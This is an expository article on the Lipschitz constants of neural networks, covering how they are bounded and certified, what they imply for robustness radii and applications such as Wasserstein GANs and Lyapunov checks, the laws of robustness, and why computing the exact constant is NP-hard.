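# Fitting neural networks to Lipschitz functions and verifying the constant

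## What a Lipschitz constant measures and how it is bounded from two sides

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest such multiple is its Lipschitz constant. The function 3x has constant 3 and the sine function has constant 1, but the square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has none, because its graph becomes vertical at 0. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a mathematician at Bonn. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), he first wrote an inequality of this type in 1864, while studying the convergence of Fourier series, and later used the condition to determine when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

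A neural network's Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Many trained image classifiers change their answer after alterations to a picture that are too small for a viewer to notice. Such altered pictures are called adversarial examples. A proof that the constant is small would rule them out up to a definite size of alteration, at least for pictures where the network scores its chosen class well above the others.

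### Pairs, norms and regions

Take two different inputs x and y. Their difference quotient is the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

The Lipschitz constant of f on a region is the supremum of these quotients over all pairs of distinct inputs in the region, that is, the smallest number that no quotient exceeds. Some pair may reach it, or the quotients may only get arbitrarily close to it without reaching it.

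The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a vector. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, allow any norm for the inputs and any other for the outputs. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value. The Lipschitz constant can vary greatly with the choice of norms, so it means little unless they are stated. For example, suppose a function adds up the 784 pixel values of a small greyscale image. If the ℓ1 norm measures the change in the image, the constant is 1. With the Euclidean norm it is 28, the square root of 784. With the ℓ∞ norm it is 784, since brightening every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in that norm but raises the sum by 7.84.

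The constant also depends on the region. The function x² has constant 2 between −1 and 1, constant 20 between −10 and 10, and no finite constant on the whole line. A global constant applies to the entire input space, and a local constant applies to a stated part of it, such as a small box around one input. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, warns against confusing local constants with "local Lipschitz continuity", which in analysis means only that every point has some neighbourhood with a finite constant. The function x² is locally Lipschitz in this sense, although it has no finite global constant.

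### Layers, weights and the spectral norm

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix W of weights, adds a vector b of biases, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the result. Training adjusts the weights and biases. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a layer's output comes from one neuron, and a ReLU neuron is "on" when the input to its ReLU is positive and "off" when it is negative.

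Without the activation, a single layer's outputs for x and y differ by W(x − y), because the bias cancels. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. In Euclidean length, this is the spectral norm of W, or its largest singular value. For example, a two-by-two matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5 turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with semi-axes 3 and 0.5, so its spectral norm is 3. For other norms, the constant is the operator norm, the largest value of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v. ReLU has constant 1, since it never moves two numbers further apart.

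Feedforward networks built from standard layers always have a finite global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues name one exception, the attention layers of transformers, whose output can change at an unbounded rate as the input grows. Even when the constant is finite, its value is unknown after training.

### From pairs of inputs to slopes

A network with several layers can stretch distances by different amounts near different inputs. The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input, describes this local stretching. Very close to a given input, the network is approximately an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) whose matrix is the Jacobian at that input. On a convex region, which contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm over all inputs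 in the region where the network is differentiable.

This equality follows from a lower and an upper bound. The constant is at least the operator norm of the Jacobian at any differentiable input inside the region, because the difference quotient for a small step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most approaches that norm as the step shrinks. The upper bound comes from the straight line between any two inputs. Each short segment of the line changes the output by at most its length times the largest operator norm along the line, so the total change is at most that norm times the distance between the inputs.

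The region must be convex so that the straight path between any two inputs stays inside it. Suppose the region consists of the open intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3), and f is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The derivative is 0 at every point in the region, but an input just below 1 and another just above 2 give a difference quotient close to 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the convexity condition explicitly. Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open region, but their proof integrates along the segment between the two inputs, so it also needs convexity.

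ReLU has a kink at zero, and at some inputs a ReLU network has no derivative at all. This does no harm to the equality. Rademacher's theorem guarantees that a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. A walk could still run along a kink for its whole length, and Jordan and Dimakis deal with that case by a separate lemma: the rate of change along such a path never exceeds the rates at differentiable points nearby. (What software returns when it differentiates exactly at a kink is another matter, and it can be wrong.)

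For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant reduces from a supremum over infinitely many pairs of inputs to a maximum over finitely many matrices. The activation pattern at an input records which neurons are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, every ReLU multiplies its input by a fixed 1 or 0, so the whole network is a single affine map. With one hidden layer, the matrix of that map is W₂DW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region, and a network has only finitely many. A line segment between two inputs crosses finitely many regions, and the Jacobian is constant inside each one. Hence, as Splittgerber proves for piecewise linear networks in general, the constant is the largest operator norm among the matrices of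 the linear regions. The number of matrices can be enormous, since 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and computing the maximum exactly is hard in the worst case.

### One pair against all pairs

Suppose two inputs lie 0.1 apart and their outputs lie 0.3 apart. The difference quotient is 3, so the constant is at least 3, whatever quotients other pairs give. The operator norm of a single Jacobian also gives a strict lower bound, and Splittgerber computes such bounds at randomly chosen inputs where the function is differentiable. But even if a million other pairs all gave quotients below 3, the constant could still be 50, because the function might be steeper between the tested inputs. An upper bound must hold for every pair, including those nobody has evaluated.

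*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots whose real behaviour differs from their simulator. Its method needs a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two, but the only data are a few observed movements. Observed pairs can refute a proposed bound, but they cannot establish that it holds away from the observed points. Given any function that fits the observations, one can add a smooth bump inside a small ball that contains none of them. The new function still fits the data, and the bump can be arbitrarily high and steep. For the same reason, if one can only query a neural network, no finite set of queries gives a finite upper bound on its Lipschitz constant.

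A neural network's weights are usually available, so a proof can use them to bound the difference quotient for all pairs of inputs at once, without testing any. For a single layer with weight matrix W, the inequality ‖Wv‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖v‖ holds for every vector v, so the spectral norm ‖W‖ is an upper bound on every difference quotient. For deeper networks, such arguments usually give bounds that are too large, because they have to allow for combinations of neurons that no actual input activates together, or for worst cases in successive layers that never occur together.

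The true constant lies between an empirical estimate and a certified bound. An empirical estimate comes from evaluating the network at chosen inputs, and the largest rate of change found is a lower bound. A certified bound comes with a proof that the constant is no larger. The gap is the certified bound divided by the empirical estimate for the same network, norms and region. If sampling finds 3 and a proof gives 12, the gap is 4, and the constant could be anything from 3 to 12. The gap alone does not show whether the search missed larger values or the proof gave a loose bound. Some methods also extrapolate from the sampled values to estimate the true maximum. Jordan and Dimakis list these separately as heuristic estimates, since they may be above or below the constant and so do not bound it.

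### What the number buys

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. For the class picked at an input x, the margin at any input is that class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier keeps picking that class as long as the margin is positive. If the margin has Lipschitz constant K as a function of the input, moving the input by a distance r lowers the margin by at most Kr. The predicted class therefore cannot change while r is smaller than the certified radius, which is the margin at x divided by K. For example, a margin of 2 and a constant of 4 give a certified radius of 0.5, so no change to the input smaller than 0.5 can change the predicted class.

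The radius guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a classifier that is wrong at x makes the same error throughout the certified neighbourhood. As Brau and colleagues point out, a large margin alone does not guarantee stability, because in a steep network the margin can shrink to zero within a very short distance.

Underestimating K can make a guarantee false, while overestimating it only makes the guarantee weaker. Suppose the true constant is 4, and the margin of 2 at x falls at that full rate in some direction. The two scores are then level at distance 0.5, and the class changes a little further on. Someone who has only sampled the network and found no slope above 1 would announce a radius of 2, which is false. Someone with a crude proof that the constant is at most 40 would announce a radius of 0.05, which is true but ten times smaller than it could be. At another input, where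 the margin falls more slowly, the radius of 2 might be correct, but the calculation would not justify it. Luo and colleagues likewise note that a local constant estimated from sampled gradients may be closer to the truth than a proved bound, but yields no formal certificate.

A similar error can occur even when the constant is correct. Many methods bound the constant L of the whole vector of scores, but the safe radius depends on the constant K of the margin, which is the difference between two scores. If the vector of scores moves by a Euclidean distance of 1, one score can rise by 1/√2 while a rival falls by 1/√2, which changes the margin by √2. The safe radius is therefore the margin divided by √2·L, or about 0.35 for a margin of 2 and L = 4. Leaving out the √2 means using a K that may be too small. The factor is 2 when the ℓ∞ norm measures both inputs and scores, and 1 when the ℓ1 norm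 does.

The same asymmetry holds outside classification. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) studies how to find the highest point of an unknown function from noisy samples. Each sample, combined with a Lipschitz constant, sets an upper limit on the function's value elsewhere, and the method discards regions where that limit is too low for them to contain the highest point. The method never discards the best point if the assumed constant is at least the true one and the samples' error ranges hold. With a smaller constant, the upper limit can fall below the function's actual value, so the method may discard good points. The robot method of Huang and colleagues also depends on a valid Lipschitz bound for its guarantee, and their experiments include failures under incorrect bounds. A bound that is too small can still agree with every observed pair, because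 the function may be steepest where no one has observed it.

### Two networks with constant 1

Some networks are so small that anyone can find their constants by hand, which makes them useful for checking a method of estimation. Both of the following have one input, one output and two hidden ReLU neurons without biases. The first neuron receives x and the second receives −x. The networks differ only in the sign with which the second neuron enters the output:

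- Network A: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- Network B: ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For positive x, the first neuron is on and the second is off, and both networks return x. For negative x, the first neuron is off and the second outputs −x, which is positive. Network A returns this value unchanged, while network B flips its sign and returns x. Network A therefore computes the absolute value |x|, a common test function in research on Lipschitz networks, and network B computes x.

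Each network has two linear regions, one on either side of zero. Network A has slopes −1 and 1, and network B has slope 1 in both regions. The largest absolute slope is 1, so both networks have a global Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. This result does not depend on the choice of norm, because with one input and one output every norm mentioned above is the absolute value. The activation pattern changes at zero in both networks, but only network A has a kink there, since the two affine pieces of network B form one straight line.

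## Why a close fit does not fix the slope

Networks A and B have constant 1 by design. Training, by contrast, adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to given values, without directly controlling the slopes. This is fine for many purposes. But in some applications the Lipschitz bound takes priority, because the target function satisfies it or a later calculation relies on it. In those applications, a network that fits well but exceeds the bound can make the result wrong.

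### Applications that start from a bound

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is a heap of mass, it is the smallest average distance that the mass must travel to turn one heap into the other. By a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, it is also the largest possible difference between the averages of f under the two distributions, where f is any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

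Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, train a neural network, the critic, to make this difference as large as possible, and use it to improve a second network that generates images. A critic with constant at most 1 gives a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance, but a critic with constant K can give up to K times the distance. In one of their examples, the two distributions lie on parallel lines a distance θ apart, so the Wasserstein distance is θ. A critic with slope 3 between the lines would give 3θ. A fixed K only rescales the training signal, but if K drifts during training, one can no longer compare values from different stages. Arjovsky and colleagues keep K finite by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, which they call a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. Later methods penalise steep critics instead. *Point Cloud GAN* (2018) notes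 that such a penalty does not guarantee that the critic satisfies the constraint or that its value is a lower bound on the distance.

Control engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system returns to a target state or stays near it. Like an energy, the function is positive away from the target and decreases along every trajectory. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train networks as such functions and then verify the conditions on boxes of states. For a quantity Φ that must be at least zero, their simplest check evaluates Φ at the midpoint of a box and subtracts K times the distance from the midpoint to a corner. If the result is at least zero, so is Φ everywhere in the box, provided that K is at least the Lipschitz constant of Φ. Suppose Φ is 0.5 at the midpoint and the corners are 0.1 away.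 With K = 4, the result is 0.1 and the box passes. But if the Lipschitz constant is actually 8, the correct result is −0.3, and the box may contain states where Φ is negative.

A planner may also use a network that predicts a robot's next state from its present state and action. An error in the state can grow at each step by a factor of up to the network's constant. Over ten steps, the error can grow by a factor of up to 1.63 if the constant is 1.05, and up to 57.7 if it is 1.5. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) uses a bound β on how fast the network's Jacobian changes. Its planner repeatedly replaces the learned dynamics with a linear approximation around the current plan and solves the resulting easier problem. For a change Δ, the approximation is wrong by at most (β/2)‖Δ‖². Younger computes β from bounds on the layers and from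 the width δ over which the activation function is smoothed. Without a finite β, the proof that the planner converges no longer applies. A bound on the slope alone would not be enough, because the smoothed activation has constant 1 for every δ but its curvature grows as 1/δ.

Sometimes the target's constant is known exactly. For example, it is 1 for the signed distance function of a solid object, which gives the distance to the object's surface, with a minus sign inside. Graphics programs use this function for sphere tracing, which finds where a ray meets the object by repeatedly moving along the ray by the distance value, since no surface lies closer than that. If a network fitted to the function overestimates the distance, the ray can jump through the surface. Coiffier and Béthune (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, therefore use networks with constant at most 1 by construction.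 The output of such a network cannot exceed the distance to its own zero surface, even far from the object, where ordinary fitted networks tend to get worse.

### Small errors in value, large errors in slope

An ordinary fitted network can miss such a bound by a wide margin while its values are almost perfect. Network C computes |x| plus a narrow triangular spike:

C(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1000·ReLU(x − a) − 2000·ReLU(x − a − h) + 1000·ReLU(x − a − 2h)

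Here a is any positive number, say 0.5, and h is half a millionth. The first two terms are network A. At x = a the third ReLU turns on and adds a slope of 1000. At a + h the fourth turns on and changes the added slope to −1000. At a + 2h the last one returns the added slope to 0, and the network computes |x| again. The resulting spike is one millionth wide and 1000 × 0.0000005 = 0.0005 high, so C never differs from |x| by more than 0.0005. But |x| already has slope 1 there, so C has slope 1001 on the rising side of the spike and −999 on the falling side, which makes its Lipschitz constant 1001.

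The spike barely affects the usual measures of fit. Over the interval from −1 to 1, the mean squared difference between C and |x| is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and random test inputs would almost certainly miss the spike. Making it half as high and a tenth as wide improves the fit but makes its sides five times steeper. A limit on the error in values therefore does not limit the slope, even if it holds at every input.

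A small error in values does limit the difference quotient between inputs that are far apart. If a network stays within e of a function with Lipschitz constant L, its quotient for two inputs a distance r apart is at most L + 2e/r. For network C, with L = 1 and e = 0.0005, the quotient is at most 1.01 for any two inputs at least 0.1 apart. Any larger quotient must come from a closer pair, and close pairs are the ones that matter for adversarial examples and derivatives.

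One might hope to read the constant off the training data. The largest slope between training points is

L_D = max over i ≠ j of |y_i − y_j| / ‖x_i − x_j‖

If the values y_i are exact, L_D is a lower bound on the target's constant, and also on the network's if the network passes through all the points. It need not be an upper bound on either, because it is a maximum over only finitely many pairs. For example, samples of |x| on both sides of the spike give L_D = 1 at most, and network C fits them all exactly. In their experiments, Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, estimate the target's constant by multiplying L_D by 1.05, a practical safety margin that does not prove an upper bound.

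One experiment compared ordinary ReLU networks with a formula whose Lipschitz constant could be set, using 50 exact samples of a random target with constant exactly 1 on a square. Over 20 runs, the networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer had a mean squared error of 0.00006, against 0.0026 for the formula, but they were also steeper. The largest difference quotient among 1,000 fresh points averaged 1.11 for these networks, 1.09 for networks twice as wide, and 1.03 for the formula. The excess is mild, as one would expect with such a smooth target, but these quotients are only lower bounds on the networks' constants. The formula's constant cannot be above 1.05, since L_D cannot exceed the target's constant of 1.

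### Fitting the data with a chosen constant

The formula in that experiment goes back to the mathematicians Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney. Given data points x_i with values y_i, and any L that is at least L_D, define

f(x) = min over i of (y_i + L·‖x − x_i‖)

Each term is an upward-opening cone with its tip at a data point and slope L, and f equals the lowest cone at every x. At a data point x_j, the j-th term equals y_j. Every other term is at least as large, because y_j − y_i is at most L times the distance between the two points, so f(x_j) = y_j. Since f is a minimum of functions with constant L, its constant is at most L. It is also at least L. If some pair of data points has a quotient of exactly L, f has the same quotient between them because it passes through both. Otherwise, the other cones lie strictly above f at each data point, so close to the point f is a single cone with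 slope L.

Replacing the minimum with a maximum and the plus sign with a minus gives a second function, made of cones that open downward. In *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) recall the classical result that every function with constant at most L that passes through the data lies between these two. At an input x, the two differ by at most 2L times the distance from x to the nearest data point. If the target's constant is at most L, the midpoint between them, which Hong and colleagues use, is therefore wrong by at most L times that distance.

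L can be too large or too small. Suppose the data are samples of |x| at −1, 0 and 1. With L = 1, the upper and lower functions both equal |x| between −1 and 1, so the three points determine the target on that interval. With L = 2, the value at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1. With L = 0.5, the upper function equals 0.5 at x = 1, where the sample is 1, so it no longer fits the data.

Hong and colleagues also turn the midpoint formula into a ReLU network without any training. The network computes the ℓ1 distance from a data point by summing ReLU(x − b) + ReLU(b − x) over the coordinates. Each of these terms is network A shifted to b. The smaller of two numbers s and t is ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) − ReLU(t − s). Comparing terms in pairs and keeping the smaller of each pair finds the minimum of N terms in about log₂ N rounds. The number of nonzero weights in the finished network is proportional to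 N, and its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ1 norm is at most L. So a ReLU network can fit exact data and respect a chosen bound. The constants of the networks in the experiment exceeded 1 because their training did not enforce that bound.

### Accuracy in many dimensions

Knowing L gives accurate values only near data points, and in many dimensions it takes an enormous number of points to have one near every input. A grid with spacing about ε/L is enough to approximate a function with constant L on the unit cube to within ε, but in d dimensions that grid has about (L/ε)^d points. In *Generating Rectifiable Measures through ReLU Neural Networks*, Riegler, Bühler and colleagues (2026) build an explicit ReLU network that places a pyramid-shaped bump at each of (N + 1)^d grid points and gives the bump the target's value there. The error is at most L/N, where L is the target's constant for the ℓ∞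 norm, and the network's constant for the ℓ1 norm is no larger than the target's. For L = 1 and an error of 0.01, this takes 101 grid points in one dimension, 10,201 in two, and more than 10¹⁵⁷¹ for a 784-pixel image.

The theorem also covers rounding the values at the grid points by up to δ. This adds δ to the error in values but 2Nδ to the bound on the Lipschitz constant. With N = 1000, a rounding error of 0.0005 can add 1 to the slope, a milder form of the spike in network C.

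A cleverer method cannot avoid the exponential growth. We can divide the cube into cells with sides of length 4ε/L and give each cell a pyramid of slope L that rises to 2ε or falls to −2ε at the centre. We can choose the direction in each cell separately, and the resulting function always has Lipschitz constant L. An approximation with error below ε must have the correct sign at every centre, so a family of networks that can approximate all these functions must be able to produce every combination of signs. There are about (L/(4ε))^d cells, each with an independent choice of sign. Hong and colleagues prove a precise version of this for any family of L-Lipschitz functions. They also cite earlier work in which the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of choices, with N weights achieving an error as small as N^(−2/d) instead of N^(−1/d). This requires the weights to jump as the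 target changes gradually, and the number of weights still grows exponentially with d.

### Networks with the right constant exist

All of these constructions store the target's values at chosen points. Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, proves a more general theorem about ordinary networks with one hidden layer. For every L, every bounded region and every ε > 0, there is a width m at which such networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant at most L to within ε on that region, while keeping their own constants at most L. The activation function can be ReLU or any continuously differentiable function that is not a polynomial.

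The proof first lowers the target function's Lipschitz constant slightly, so that later approximation steps can raise it without exceeding the original bound. Suppose L = 1 and the problem is scaled so that the target f is 0 at the origin and never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Multiplying f by 1 − ε/2 changes its values by at most ε/2 and lowers its constant to 1 − ε/2. A smooth function can approximate the result to within ε/4 while keeping its own constant at most 1 − ε/4. A network can then approximate the smooth function's values to within ε/4 and its partial derivatives closely enough to add at most ε/4 to the constant. The network's total error is therefore at most ε, and its constant is at most 1. ReLU networks have no derivative at their kinks, so for them Eckstein first averages the network over small balls and then lets the radius of the balls go to zero.

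The width still depends on f. To remove this dependence, Eckstein uses a finite list of functions such that every function with Lipschitz constant at most L is within ε/2 of one on the list, up to adding a constant. Approximating each function on the list to within ε/2 and taking the largest width needed gives a single width m that works for every f.

Ordinary training does not match the derivatives, so the theorem does not help anyone check a trained network. Networks A and C are both within 0.0005 of |x|. The theorem guarantees that a network like A exists, but it provides no way to tell whether training has produced A or C. The proof also gives no usable value for m, because it gets the finite list from a compactness argument that does not construct the list. The theorem limits only the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Limiting the norm of every layer is a stricter condition and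 gives different results.

### Noisy labels force the constant up

A function that closely fits exact values can have a small or large constant, but noise in the labels can force the constant to be large. Suppose the target is flat, two training inputs lie 0.001 apart, and their labels are wrong by +0.1 and −0.1. Any function that passes through both points has a constant of at least 200. L_D is then no longer a lower bound on the target's constant, because it also reflects the noise. To handle the noise, Hong and colleagues average the labels of nearby points before applying the midpoint formula. Sanjuan and colleagues instead let the fitted values differ from the labels and minimise the average misfit plus a penalty proportional to the largest slope between chosen pairs of points.

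Close pairs are unavoidable when many points lie in few dimensions. Neighbours among n points in a bounded d-dimensional region are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves that any function that interpolates noisy data must, in the worst case, have a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d). This bound is about 100 for 10,000 points in the plane. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions it is barely more than 1, which is practically no restriction.

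In high dimensions the difficulty comes from the size of the network instead. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so one can put a smooth bump at each and fit any labels from −1 to 1 with a moderate constant. This takes about nd parameters, since one must store n points with d coordinates each. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that one cannot do much better. Their theorem concerns n independent samples with labels between −1 and 1, under these assumptions:

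- The functions come from a family with p parameters of bounded size, and a small change in the parameters changes the function's values only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. For any bounded function with constant L, the probability that its value differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for a fixed number c. Uniform points on a sphere and suitably scaled Gaussian points qualify, as do mixtures of not too many such distributions.
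- The labels contain noise. Their average variance for a given input, σ², is greater than 0.
- The dimension d is large enough compared with the accuracy in question.

Then, with high probability over the samples, every function in the family with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

(ε/σ)·√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. Take 60,000 training images with 784 pixels, scaled to a diameter of about 1, and leave out the constants and logarithms. A network with 60,000 parameters that fits the noise must have a constant of about √784 = 28 or more. The lower bound falls to 1 only at 47 million parameters.

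The proof begins with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is L and random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function's values cluster around its mean, so it cannot be near 1 and near −1 on sizeable shares of the inputs. For at least one of the two labels, the chance of a match is therefore at most about exp(−d/L²), and the chance of matching all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Up to logarithms, a family with p bounded parameters behaves roughly like a list of exp(p) functions, so some function in it can fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². Equivalently, L must be at least about √(nd/p). *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that the argument needs isoperimetry because, without any assumption on the inputs, the standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities gives a probability that does not depend on L. Wu and colleagues prove a bound for bounded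 data without isoperimetry, but it is of order √(n/p), without the factor √d.

The law does not apply to a network that stops improving at the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a way to avoid its conclusion. They also compare the law with earlier experiments on handwritten digits, in which networks became robust between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. If every pixel counts as a dimension, the law predicts far more parameters than that. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, it predicts 1 to 10 million, but they call this comparison highly speculative. The law also gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a network with ample parameters may still have a far larger constant than the law requires.

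The limit on parameter size is essential for deep networks, because Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. It is unnecessary for networks with one hidden layer, at least with ReLU and other piecewise linear activations. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that a network with m hidden neurons must have a constant of order √(n/m), up to a logarithm, however large its weights are. The proof uses the fact that, once neurons with the same kink are merged and each neuron's input weights are scaled to length 1, crossing a neuron's kink changes the slope by that neuron's output weight. The slope of a function with constant L stays between −L and L, so no output weight exceeds 2L in absolute value. The largest output weight in network C is 2000, so we know without evaluating the network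 that its constant is at least 1000.

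## Why the exact constant is hard to compute

One can find the constant of network C by comparing the slopes of its five linear regions. The same method works for any ReLU network if one computes the Jacobian in every linear region and takes the largest operator norm, but this is hard when the network has many regions.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, spell out the procedure layer by layer. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a hyperplane, which is a line for a network with two inputs and a plane for one with three. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes cut the space into at most

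1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For fixed d, this grows like n^d. Inside one piece, the inputs to the second hidden layer are affine functions of x, so each second-layer neuron also switches along a hyperplane there, and the layer cuts the piece into at most that many smaller ones. A linear program checks which of them have positive volume. A network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and an output layer, so the number of regions is of order n^((ℓ−1)d) at most.

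A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, and at most about 1.9 × 10¹³ with ten. With 100 inputs or more, all 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns can occur. Adding a second hidden layer of the same width raises the limit for two inputs to about 26 million.

### The longest sum of vectors

A large number of regions makes listing slow, but a cleverer method might find the steepest region without visiting the rest. One small family of networks shows why this is difficult. Take one hidden layer, no biases, and output weights that all equal 1:

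f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ReLU(a₂·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x)

The vector a_r contains the weights into neuron r. Wherever f is differentiable, its gradient is the sum of the a_r over the active neurons. With the Euclidean norm, the constant is therefore at most R, the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the a_r.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that the constant is exactly R. Let z be the longest sum, and let u be the unit vector in the same direction. For each vector a_r in the subset that sums to z, ReLU(a_r·u) is at least a_r·u, and for the others it is at least 0. Adding these bounds gives f(u) ≥ z·u = R. Since f(0) = 0, the difference quotient for the inputs 0 and u is at least R.

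Suppose there are three neurons and two inputs, with a₁ = (3, 1), a₂ = (−1, 3) and a₃ = (−2, −3). There are eight subsets:

| Vectors added | Sum | Length | Gradient of a linear region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| a₁ | (3, 1) | 3.16 | yes |
| a₂ | (−1, 3) | 3.16 | yes |
| a₃ | (−2, −3) | 3.61 | yes |
| a₁, a₂ | (2, 4) | 4.47 | yes |
| a₁, a₃ | (1, −2) | 2.24 | yes |
| a₂, a₃ | (−3, 0) | 3.00 | yes |
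| a₁, a₂, a₃ | (0, 1) | 1.00 | no |

The constant is √20, or about 4.47. Because 0.9a₁ + 0.7a₂ + a₃ = 0, the inputs to the three neurons can never be all positive or all negative, so two of the subsets do not correspond to any region. A search that starts with the longest vector and adds one vector at a time does not find the constant. It starts with a₃ and stops at 3.61, because adding either of the other vectors makes the sum shorter.

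The set of all sums λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ, with every λ between 0 and 1, is a zonotope. In the example it is a hexagon whose six corners are the gradients of the six linear regions. So computing the constant of f means finding the corner of this zonotope that is farthest from the origin.

Some well-known hard problems, such as maximum cut, are special cases of this task. A graph is a set of vertices with edges between some of them, and the maximum cut problem is to divide the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between the groups. We give each vertex a vector with one coordinate per edge. An edge's coordinate is 1 for one of its endpoints, −1 for the other, and 0 for every other vertex. If we add up the vectors of one group, the sum has a 0 for each edge inside either group and a 1 or −1 for each edge between the groups. The squared length of the sum is therefore the number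 of edges between the groups, and the Lipschitz constant of f is the square root of the largest possible number of such edges. For a triangle, the best division separates one vertex from the other two and cuts two edges, so the constant is √2. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, use the same identity for a related problem in control engineering.

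Maximum cut is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm for maximum cut exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, were the first to prove that computing the Euclidean constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. They started from the problem of minimising a concave quadratic function on a cube. Finding the longest sum is also a problem of this form, since maximising the squared length of s₁a₁ + … + sₙaₙ over numbers s_r between 0 and 1 is the same as minimising its negative.

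### Approximate values

For many purposes, a value within 10% of the constant would be good enough. A problem is hard to approximate within some factor if an algorithm that guarantees only that accuracy could be used to solve an NP-hard problem. Maximum cut is hard to approximate within any factor below 17/16. The square root of 17/16 is about 1.03, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to approximate the constant of a network with one hidden layer to within 3%.

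Jordan and Dimakis proved a much stronger result for ReLU networks with more layers, using the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm on the inputs. They encoded in a network the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, they showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the constant within a factor of N^(1−c), for any fixed c > 0, where N is the length of the network's description. For a description a million symbols long and c = 0.1, that factor is about 250,000. Froese and colleagues describe the result as NP-hardness, which does not need the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

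### Few inputs

The maximum-cut network has one input for every edge of the graph, so the problem might be hard because there are so many inputs. Data often lie near a surface of much lower dimension. For a fixed number of inputs d and a fixed depth, listing the regions takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) times a power of the input's length n, where g may grow very quickly but the power does not depend on d. With n = 1000 and d = 10, for example, 2^d·n³ is about 10¹², while n^d is 10³⁰.

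Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for the Lipschitz constant. The problem they study is W[1]-hard in d, so such an algorithm would give one for a whole class of problems that researchers believe have none, including finding k vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them.

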